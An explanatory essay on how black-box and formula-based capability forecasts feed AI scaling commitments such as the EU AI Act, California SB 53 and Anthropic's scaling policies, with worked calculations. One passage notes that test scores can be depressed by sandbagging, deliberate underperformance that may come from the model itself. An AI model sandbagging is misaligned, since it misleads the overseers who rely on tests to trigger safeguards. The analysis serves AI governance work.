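# Black-box versus mechanistic capability forecasts as inputs to AI scaling commitments

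## What is being predicted, and the two ways to predict it

A capability forecast is a prediction of what an AI model will be able to do, made before anyone can test the model directly. These forecasts matter to policy because several AI companies and some legislatures have adopted scaling commitments, which are promises or legal duties to add safeguards, notify an authority, run tests or pause when a model reaches, or looks likely to reach, a stated level of ability. Someone then has to judge whether a model that does not exist yet, or that nobody has tested recently, will reach that level. The forecaster can use a short published formula, which outsiders can recompute, or train a neural network on past training runs. Such networks have beaten the formulas in some tests, but nobody can follow step by step how they reach their predictions. In this debate the formula is usually called "mechanistic"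 and the network "black box", though "mechanistic" is a loose description of the formula.

### From compute to capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, a developer would need roughly a thousand chips running for a year to reach 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Compute suits early rules because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud provider can verify it. But it is a crude proxy for what a model can do, and Heim and Koessler would use it only as a first filter.

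A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. A loss of ℓ on one token means that the model gave the correct token a probability of e^(−ℓ), so a loss of 0.69 means a probability of about one half. Developers average the loss over a large body of text that the model has not seen.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past runs, for how the loss falls as compute, data or model size grows. The simplest form is L = αC^(−β), where C is compute and L is the part of the loss that more training can remove. Each tenfold increase in compute then shrinks L by the same proportion, which would be about 11% if β were 0.05.

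A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. A model's accuracy is the share it gets right.

The people who write scaling commitments care less about these numbers than about whether a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Getting from planned compute to that question takes three inferences, each weaker than the one before. Compute predicts loss fairly well. Loss predicts benchmark scores less well. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that as models grow, some task scores rise steadily, some flatten out and some fall. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a smooth loss curve can also hide an abrupt jump in a score that depends on passing a threshold. The inference from benchmark scores to real-world ability is the weakest. The *International AI Safety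 Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which many tests are outdated or narrow, or contain questions that the model already saw in training. The formula and the network both forecast only losses or test scores, so someone still has to decide which test stands for the danger.

### Why a commitment may need a forecast

Anthropic published the first of these policies in 2023, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists similar capability thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic promised in the original policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. To keep such a promise, a company needs some idea of when its models will reach that level.

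Frequent testing can't replace forecasting because safeguards take months to build and so can't be switched on the day a test comes back positive. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026), in its public log of policy changes, described four layers of protection against misuse that its teams were building for a stricter tier. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still placed all of its models in the tier below. Other duties apply while a model is still in training. In the same version, Anthropic committed to monitor models' capabilities during pretraining, the main training run, and to pause a run if the model became as capable as one whose required security was not yet in place.

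*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that security policy assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared does far more harm than building tests too early. That seems right for tests and paperwork, but less obviously right for a duty to halt a very expensive training run, where a false alarm is also harmful. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led AI project, would therefore leave a significant buffer between the capabilities that a developer must report and those that require it to stop work.

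The same logic applies to any single duty. Suppose a rule-writer wants a safeguard in place once a model can score 60%, the threshold, on a test of laboratory skill. Because forecasts can be wrong, the rule-writer might start the duty when the forecast reaches 55%, the trigger, which leaves a safety margin of five points. Less accurate forecasts require a wider margin, so the rule will apply to more harmless models.

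### Before training, between tests, after tests

Before training, the developer decides whether to notify a regulator or start building safeguards. It knows the planned compute, data and design but has no results from the run. A rough forecast may be enough, since preparing early takes fairly few resources.

Between tests, the developer must judge whether it can wait for the next round. Thorough testing for dangerous capabilities is slow, and Anthropic allowed about a month for it. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy therefore called for a full round only when a model had gained a factor of four in effective compute, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data, so a model with four times as much performs as though the developer had quadrupled the older model's training compute.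 This schedule is safe only if no model can go from comfortably below a threshold to above it between rounds, so relying on it means forecasting, at least implicitly, that none will.

Anthropic's record shows how hard this forecast is. Its first policy mentioned a sixfold buffer, but Anthropic conceded in its 2024 review that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough guesses. It thought the risk was minimal at the time but noted that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

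Models also improve after training ends. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later enhancements can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, which is more than the fourfold gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that reasoning models do better when they use more computation when answering. A forecast based only on training compute will miss both effects.

After test results, the next thing to predict is whether progress is on trend or faster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold depends, among other conditions, on whether the company observes or expects double the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. In the policy's worked example, a normal year brings three times the compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute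 grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

The forecast supplies the baseline here, and a modest error in it matters a lot. If the true unaided rate were 12-fold a year, doubling the pace would mean 144-fold growth, and a year of 81-fold growth would be only about 1.8 times the normal pace. Nobody can check this baseline by waiting, because it describes a world in which AI did not help.

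### One formula and one network

A parametric law is a formula with a few fitted constants. Hu and colleagues use a common one for turning loss into benchmark accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here L is the model's average loss, b is the score from pure guessing, a is the most a model can gain above that, L₀ is the loss at which it has made half the gain, and k sets how steeply the score changes with loss. Suppose a four-choice test has the invented constants b = 0.25, a = 0.70, L₀ = 2.6 and k = −5. A model with a loss of 2.6 should then score 60%, and one with a loss of 2.4 should score 76%. A critic who thinks L₀ should be 2.5 can redo the calculation and get 69% for the second model instead of 76%, so both sides know that they disagree about one constant and how much it changes the forecast.

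A learned predictor is a neural network or similar model trained on records of past runs. Hu and colleagues built one called NeuNeu. It takes a model's benchmark scores so far, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities the model assigned to 256,000 pieces of text. For example, a user might enter a score of 50%, then 60% one unit of compute later, and ask for the predicted score five units after that. NeuNeu returns a middle estimate and four other numbers that mark out a likely range.

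On 66 benchmark tasks, NeuNeu's mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between forecast and result, was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the formula above. Each method had an advantage in this comparison. Hu and colleagues gave the formula the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have, and gave NeuNeu scores from the first fifth of the run it was forecasting. Because it needs those early scores, NeuNeu in this form cannot help with the decision before training.

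NeuNeu is a "black box" in the sense that an outsider can't identify the step where a forecast went wrong. But it is small, and its code and training data are public, so an outsider can still rebuild it and run it on a laptop in seconds. By contrast, outsiders can read a formula whose inputs are company secrets, but they can't run it.

Some forecasts combine the two kinds. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (Zhang, Wen and Ma, 2026) starts from a standard scaling law and trains a language model to predict only how far each run will depart from it. This cut the error by 20 to 40%, though the method predicts loss rather than capability.

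### Why "mechanistic" is a loose word

The formula is a power law fitted to data, and calling it mechanistic is misleading because it doesn't describe how a capability comes about. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare scaling laws to Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which people found by measurement and explained only later. They write "We still do not know" about why loss follows a power law and what sets the exponent.

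Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, got scaling laws from data whose correlations had no power-law structure. This counts against a popular candidate explanation, that scaling laws come from power laws already present in the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have since derived the exponents from two measurable properties of text, without fitting any constants. Their theory covers the case where data is the bottleneck, and they tested it on two small text collections. It predicts only loss, so even if it holds at scale, predicting capability from loss would still require fitting a curve.

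The gap matters most in extrapolation, when the forecast is for models larger than, or different from, the ones used to fit the curve. Boyle's law goes wrong for gases at high pressure, but you can't tell where from the formula. Working that out took a theory of molecules. A rule-writer who adopts a parametric law similarly has a formula without a theory that explains when it fails. They can check the constants and the arithmetic, but confidence that the curve continues has to come from how well it predicted runs left out of the fit, preferably at the scale the decision concerns.

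A mechanistic forecast, by contrast, is based on the internal parts of a model that produce a capability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small two-layer models that differed only in their random starting point. Each model abruptly learned to continue a repeated sequence, so that after seeing A B C and then A B, it predicted C. This skill relies on an internal component that looks back at the previous token, and the component forms first. By watching for it, Howe could forecast when each model would acquire the skill, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the run.

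Howe then tried to break the method with an artificial language in which looking back one token was useful for another reason. The component appeared in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning the skill, so every warning was false. Requiring an early behavioural sign as well removed the false alarms. Foreseeing this problem required knowing what the component was for, which Howe could not have learned from curve fitting on the original runs.

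Howe limits the claim to small models and to skills whose precursors researchers already know. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, finds that in nearly all evidence of this kind, researchers identified the precursor after training and then traced it back through saved copies of the model. The forecasts available for scaling commitments therefore come from either a formula that people can inspect or a network that is mostly opaque to them, and neither is based on an understanding of how dangerous capabilities arise.

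### What each side values

People who favour the formula want others to be able to challenge the forecast. A scaling commitment is a public promise or a law, so a regulator, a competitor or a worried employee may want to dispute the forecast behind it, and the formula gives them four constants and a table of past runs to challenge. People who favour the network care about the harm a wrong forecast can do, which open arithmetic does little to make up for. An overestimate can delay a harmless model for months, and an underestimate can lead to a dangerous model being released without safeguards.

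Much depends on whether the network keeps its advantage at the scale that matters. Hu and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice tasks, using models of up to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest systems. It also matters whether outsiders would get the data they need to make use of the formula's openness.

A rule-writer can judge either kind of predictor on error, contestability and resistance to manipulation. Error covers how far forecasts miss on average, how bad the worst misses are, and whether the misses tend to fall on the dangerous side. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected or interested party to check a forecast, dispute it and have it corrected. This requires access to data and someone obliged to answer, as well as a readable formula. Resistance to manipulation matters because the developer usually chooses which past runs go into the fit and which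 benchmark counts, and it has a financial stake in the result. Test scores can also be artificially low because of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the developer's choice or by the model itself, and this would lower the forecast from a formula and from a network alike.

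## Finding where a rule depends on a forecast

Rule-writers seldom use the word "forecast", so a reviewer has to look for predictions in other wording. Some rules require a company to act when it expects, intends or can reasonably foresee something. Others contain numbers based on predictions, such as the interval between tests. A duty that starts at a fixed amount of compute depends on a belief about what models of that size can do. Words such as "buffer" and "margin" usually mean that someone has either predicted how fast models will improve or avoided predicting it.

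Wherever a rule depends on a forecast, a reviewer can note what quantity somebody has to predict, who predicts it, what follows from the answer, and what happens when nobody is sure. If one rule applies unless the developer can show that its model falls below a threshold, and another applies only on clear evidence that the model reaches the same threshold, then only the first applies when the evidence is inconclusive.

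### Compute in the EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met", so the deadline can depend on a forecast.

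The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. Developers allocate computing resources before training starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the large pretraining run. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they must monitor actual and expected compute use for as long as the model exists, and notify the Commission if the projection crosses the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer reached it. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

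A provider can estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For many language models it can instead use the approximation

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and D is the number of training tokens. A planned model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9.0 × 10^24 operations, which is 10% under the line.

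What counts as training compute can change that answer. Suppose 1 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens are private synthetic text, selected as the best tenth of 10 trillion tokens generated by another model of the same size. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 10 trillion, including the discarded text. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the synthetic text adds about 2 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The developer now has to notify the Commission. If it had used synthetic text that was already public, it could have left those operations out.

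The Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%, so a provider could honestly estimate 9.0 × 10^24 and end up at 1.17 × 10^25. The rule has no safety margin for such an error, because the duty to notify and the presumption start at the same number. That seems tolerable here, since the provider has to keep monitoring and should catch the error during the run, and the forecast only brings forward a notification. The heavier duties begin when the model actually meets the condition. Providers still have reason to take the forecast seriously, because the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of global annual turnover since 2 August 2026.

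### Compute as a forecast of capability

The provider predicts only the model's training compute. The EU's legislators predicted capability from compute when they decided that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations would probably be among the most capable. Their rule is about as simple as a parametric law can be, with one constant and a yes-or-no answer. Anyone who knows a model's compute can apply it, even before the model exists, because it doesn't require test scores.

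Even the European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Its examples concern a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which it uses to identify general-purpose models. A system trained with 10^24 operations to play chess or model the weather exceeds that threshold but can do only one kind of task. The Commission keeps the measure partly because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number.

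People who measure risk worry more about the opposite error, where a capable model falls below the threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The guidelines let the developer leave out the compute used to train the stronger model, so the small model can stay far below 10^25 while gaining much of the stronger model's ability. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative, but someone has to notice it first.

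The constant also goes out of date. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A fixed compute figure that identifies the leading models when legislators choose it will therefore include more ordinary ones a few years later. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass the existing threshold, and the Commission had not committed to changing it.

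The Commission can change the figure on its own through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the consolidated text of 27 July on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still sets the figure at 10^25. Raising it would exclude many unremarkable models, but it would not solve the problem of distilled models and would put more of them below the threshold.

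The EU system uses a forecast of capability itself at one point. When a provider notifies the European Commission of a model, it may argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission asks it to support the argument with benchmark results, either achieved or forecast, "for example based on scaling analyses". A formula or a trained network could therefore help decide whether a model is exempt from the systemic-risk duties. The burden of proof is on the provider, so a vague forecast should count against it. The timing is odd, though, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, which may be months before training ends. A model that will be unremarkable at release could still look advanced at notification.

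### Dates and margins in the EU Code of Practice

Providers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code matters more than a voluntary code normally would because the Commission had not requested technical standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a research note that European Parliament staff keep up to date.

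Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories divide each systemic risk into tiers and must estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with their assumptions. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, wrote a sample policy for an imaginary developer, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which has a section for these timelines.

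An estimated date has no automatic consequence, but it informs a decision that does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes a measure under which signatories to the Code base "go/no-go decisions" about development, release and use on whether they judge the systemic risks acceptable. The Code also applies this to risks that a signatory can reasonably foresee becoming unacceptable soon. A developer that expects to reach the next tier in two months, but whose safeguards will take six, must therefore account for that gap now.

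Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The Code gives no number for the margin. A signatory can hardly account for past accuracy without a backtest, which compares earlier forecasts with what then happened, so a reviewer could reasonably ask to see one.

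### Intended compute in US state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations on it. Planned compute therefore counts only once training has started, whereas in the EU the duty to notify can arise before then.

A developer's intention is easier to establish than a model's capability, because budgets and chip reservations show roughly how large a training run the developer has planned. California's intention test is also narrower than the EU's test. A developer that could foresee crossing the compute threshold, but had not decided to, might have to notify the EU while remaining outside California's definition until it changed its plan or used the compute.

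The definition of a covered developer also shows whether New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 depend on a forecast. If the definition counts only compute already used, nobody has to forecast compute, but the duty starts later. The threshold itself still reflects a prediction about how much compute makes a model worth regulating. California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so the two legislatures in effect made different guesses.

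### Retesting at multiples of compute

The early company policies had less visible forecasts, in the intervals they set between tests. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, set the interval at a twofold increase. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

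Testing at shorter intervals relies less on forecasting but requires more testing. While effective compute grows 16-fold, a company that tests at every doubling runs four rounds of tests, and one that tests at every fourfold increase runs two. Nobody had shown that dangerous abilities grow slowly enough for any of these intervals to be safe, and the companies chose three different intervals, which suggests that each was a judgement call.

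OpenAI's first framework also used forecasts openly. It required tighter security if a model reached a "high" level of risk or if the company forecast that one would. This wording is better because readers can see the prediction and ask where it came from. Both companies have since revised their policies. The Future of Life Institute lists a second version of OpenAI's from April 2025 and a third version of Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

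### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy paired its fourfold testing interval with a sixfold buffer, meaning that a test should give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model that just passed could then be scaled up fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. Setting such a test requires a fairly short-range capability forecast, because the company needs to know what score today's model must stay below for one with six times the effective compute to remain safe.

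Anthropic admitted in its October 2024 review that it could not make this forecast with confidence. It thought the gap acceptable for the time being because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. In the same review, it disclosed that some tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the effect was probably small. But a test that understates ability makes the danger look further off than it is, so this error and the missing buffer would both have pushed towards too little caution.

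The new policy dropped the figure of six. Anthropic now asked its teams for "informal estimates" of how more scaling and research would change performance on the same tasks, along with an argument that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. It explained that the science of evaluation was not mature enough for it to specify precisely how large a buffer should be, though it still hoped to do so. It also lengthened the time-based interval from three months to six, because quarterly deadlines, one of which was missed by three days, had led teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality.

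Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since outsiders probably would not have discovered it. The remedy is harder to defend. A company that learns its forecasts are unreliable has a reason to widen its margin or test more often, but Anthropic removed the number from one safeguard and doubled the testing interval in another. Anthropic argues that a thorough test every six months is more informative than a hurried one every three, which may well be right. But an outsider could at least ask for evidence of a sixfold buffer, and it is much less clear what evidence would show that a model was not "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

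### The forecasts that remain

Under version 3.4 of its policy, effective from July 2026, Anthropic reports mainly on a regular schedule, publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

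A fixed six-month interval depends on a forecast because the amount a model can change in that time depends on the pace of progress. The 9-fold annual growth in Anthropic's worked example is 3-fold over six months, which is within the old fourfold interval. At the doubled pace, growth over six months would be 9-fold. A fixed interval therefore gives the least protection when progress is fastest. The separate analyses should make up for some of this if the company notices in time that a model is significantly more capable.

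The AI research threshold, which tests for doubled progress, depends more directly on forecasts, and Anthropic has had trouble defining it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, February 2026) set the test as whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. By July it was comparing the pace with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen under those conditions, over at least three generations of models. The doubling must also plausibly come from automated research, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

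Anthropic added in July that the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research while overall progress stayed level or slowed. Suppose effective compute grew ninefold in a year but would have grown only fourfold without AI's help. If ninefold was also the usual rate, the threshold would not be met. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants to catch runaway acceleration, and a steady pace gives little sign of it. As a result, a slowdown in hardware could hide a sharp rise in AI's contribution.

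A second group of forecasts concerns competitors. If Anthropic has developed a model over this threshold, or "will imminently develop" one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will do so soon, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This is the most severe consequence in the policy, but it depends on predicting the progress of companies whose training runs are secret, so clear evidence will be rare. The commitment does not apply when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, so ordinary forecasting error will tend to prevent it from taking effect. The company says it may still pause in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to.

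Sometimes a company can do without the forecast. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the previous model, whether or not the new model crossed the threshold, and it published the report for Opus 4.6. When a duty takes little work compared with the dispute over whether it applies, a rule-writer can require it every time. That won't work for a duty to halt training, which has to rely more on the forecast.

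The table lists the predictions in these rules and what depends on each.

| Rule | Quantity predicted | Who predicts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | Whether training compute will pass 10^25 operations | Provider, before and during training | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | Whether a model with that much compute is among the most capable | EU legislators, in advance; the Commission can update the figure | Duties to evaluate, reduce risk, report incidents and secure the model |
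| EU AI Act, claim to be an exception | Benchmark scores of the finished model | Provider, with the Commission as judge | Release from the systemic-risk duties, or not |
| EU Code of Practice, risk tiers | When a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | Signatory | Earlier preparation; may affect the decision to proceed |
| EU Code of Practice, safety margin | How far ability may exceed the assessment | Signatory | How much risk the signatory can accept |
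| California SB 53 | Compute the developer intends to use, once training has begun | Developer | Counts as a frontier developer from 10^26 operations |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy (superseded) | Whether a model could become dangerous within a sixfold increase in effective compute | Anthropic | Wait for the next round of tests, or strengthen safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, AI research threshold | Whether progress will double, compared with a baseline largely without AI's help | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards; outside review if the public Risk Report has significant redactions |
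| Anthropic, version 3.4, commitment when in the lead | Whether it will imminently have a model over that threshold, and whether rivals soon will | Anthropic | Delay development and deployment until it can argue that the risk is contained |

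## Forecasting with a published formula

To forecast a benchmark score with a formula, a developer first trains a set of small models. The developer uses the results to fit one curve that predicts loss from a model's size and amount of training data, and another that predicts accuracy from loss, then enters the planned model's size and amount of data to calculate its score. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this for two open models and published the fitted constants, so anyone can redo the forecast with a calculator.

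### A worked forecast

The first curve is the loss law

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, since no model can predict text perfectly. The term with A is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the term with B is the extra loss from having limited data. The exponents α and β set how fast these losses shrink.

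Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each with four amounts of data. Together these took less than 1% of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. They measured loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions, not on general text. For MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they got

$$L = 0.45 + \frac{38.07}{N^{0.23}} + \frac{100.09}{D^{0.24}}$$

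The smaller target model had 6.89 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion training tokens. The size term comes to 0.208 and the data term to 0.095, so the predicted loss is 0.753. The second curve is the logistic formula from the introduction, which with their constants becomes

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.26 + \frac{0.74}{1 + e^{4.83(L - 0.62)}}$$

A loss of 0.753 gives a predicted score of 51.5%. The finished model scored about 49%.

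Bhagia and colleagues' own forecast was closer than this, with an error of 0.6 points. They rounded the published constants to two decimal places, which is enough to explain the difference. An outside re-analysis, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), found that rounding also caused most of the poor fit in a much more influential loss law. A developer that wants outsiders to reproduce its forecast should therefore publish more digits than seem necessary.

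Suppose a critic thinks the exponent on model size should be 0.22 instead of 0.23. If nothing else changes, the forecast falls from 51.5% to 47.4%, which would use up most of a five-point safety margin.

But the critic can't fairly change the exponent alone, because the curve would no longer match the small models. If the critic also lowers A from 38 to about 31, so that the curve still passes through the largest of the small models, the forecast is 51.2%, close to the original. Changing one constant alone can make a forecast look much more fragile than it is. Refitting the whole curve to the original runs is better, but the critic can do that only if the developer releases them.

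### How far the two-step method can be trusted

Bhagia and colleagues tested their forecasts on eight benchmarks. On four of them, including MMLU, the forecasts were within about 2 points of the actual scores for both target models. The average error over all eight was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. The largest errors were on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, where the forecasts were 10 and 11 points too low. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error for a scaling commitment, because a duty that depends on the forecast would start late or not at all.

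The forecasts for the target models tended to be worse on benchmarks where the loss of the largest of the small models fluctuated near the end of its training. A reviewer can ask whether the loss fluctuated this way before the large run starts.

The forecasts also got worse when the small models used less compute. The full set of small models used 3.2% as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter target, and the resulting MMLU forecast was off by 1.3% of the true score. With runs that used only 0.1% of the target's compute, the forecast was off by about 12%. Bhagia and colleagues later applied the same small models to a 32-billion-parameter model and got larger errors than before. Even that model used only about a ninth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

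A more basic problem is that the method depends on the format of the test. Bhagia and colleagues counted a model's answer as whichever option it gave the lowest loss. Testers often show the model all the options and ask for a letter instead. In that format, models do no better than random guessing until they have several billion parameters, so the small models' scores can't be used to predict the large one's. To forecast scores in this format, Bhagia and colleagues needed results from the first quarter of one target run and the first half of the other. Those forecasts were off by less than half a point, but they came too late for any decision that a developer has to make before training. Tests of dangerous capabilities are usually hard, so small models will probably fail many of them too, without showing how a larger model would do.

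### Going straight from compute to accuracy

Each step of a two-step forecast adds its own error, and a mistake in the loss can grow when the logistic curve turns it into a score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss and use

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where C is training compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled so that pure guessing counts as zero. Suppose a model has a Q of 50% and α is 0.2 (both numbers invented). With ten times the compute, Q would rise to 65%, and with another ten times to 76%. The formula has only two constants to fit for each benchmark.

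Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested the formula on twelve benchmarks. They fitted it to the smaller runs and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2 points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, and the two-step logistic method had an average error of 4.7. On ARC-Challenge, the two-step curve fit the small runs better than one of the direct formulas did but gave a worse forecast, so a close fit to past runs is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

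Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier, when they tried a one-step formula and found it less reliable. Their formula had seven constants, which they fitted to only 16 finished small models. That probably explains most of the disagreement and suggests that the number of constants matters more than the number of steps.

The direct law is simple, but in its basic form it applies only to models with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, which Krajewski and colleagues fixed at 20. Developers often train smaller models at much higher ratios, so two models trained with the same compute can perform differently. A longer version of the law treats model size and amount of training data as separate inputs, and had an average error of 1.8 points on runs left out of the fit.

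Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The law is reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task. It also depends on the training data. Models trained only on general web text scored near chance on code and mathematics, even though the law described their other scores well. They did not test how fine-tuning after the main run changes the results, and they give no calibrated range for their forecasts. Their largest runs used around 4 × 10^22 operations, roughly a 250th of the EU's threshold. OpenAI did use a similar power law at a larger scale, to forecast GPT-4's results on a coding test from runs with as little as a thousandth of the compute.

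Some researchers have added inputs other than training compute. Krajewski and colleagues' version for code includes the number of attempts the model gets at each problem. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, add the length of the prompt, which matters because a model does better when it sees more worked examples. They fitted their formula to versions of two models and tested it on five others. Many errors were around 5 points or less, but one small model scored 26 points higher on common-sense questions than the formula predicted. METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete uses another input, a model's release date.

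### Forecasting from other models' scores

All of these methods need a series of training runs, so in practice only a developer can use them. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a way to forecast from models that other people have already trained.

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families, such as Llama 2, on standard benchmarks. These scores are strongly correlated, so a few numbers can summarize them. They computed those numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three combinations captured about 97% of the variation, and one alone, which looks like general ability, captured nearly 80%.

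Within each family, these measures of ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, but a given level of ability predicted about the same performance on other tasks whichever family the model came from. In symbols,

$$S = \theta \log C + \nu, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot S + c)}}$$

where S is the short list of abilities, θ and ν belong to one family, and w and c belong to the task and are the same for every family. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, this keeps the logistic curve of earlier benchmark laws and replaces scale with ability.

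Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve on 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. It predicted performance much better than compute alone did on tasks that other researchers had called "emergent", where small models score near zero and large ones suddenly succeed. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newly released models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and the forecasts held up. This is better evidence than most forecasting papers offer, because nobody could have adjusted the curve to suit models that did not exist yet. Their best-known result, that they could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models, has less evidence behind it, because they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

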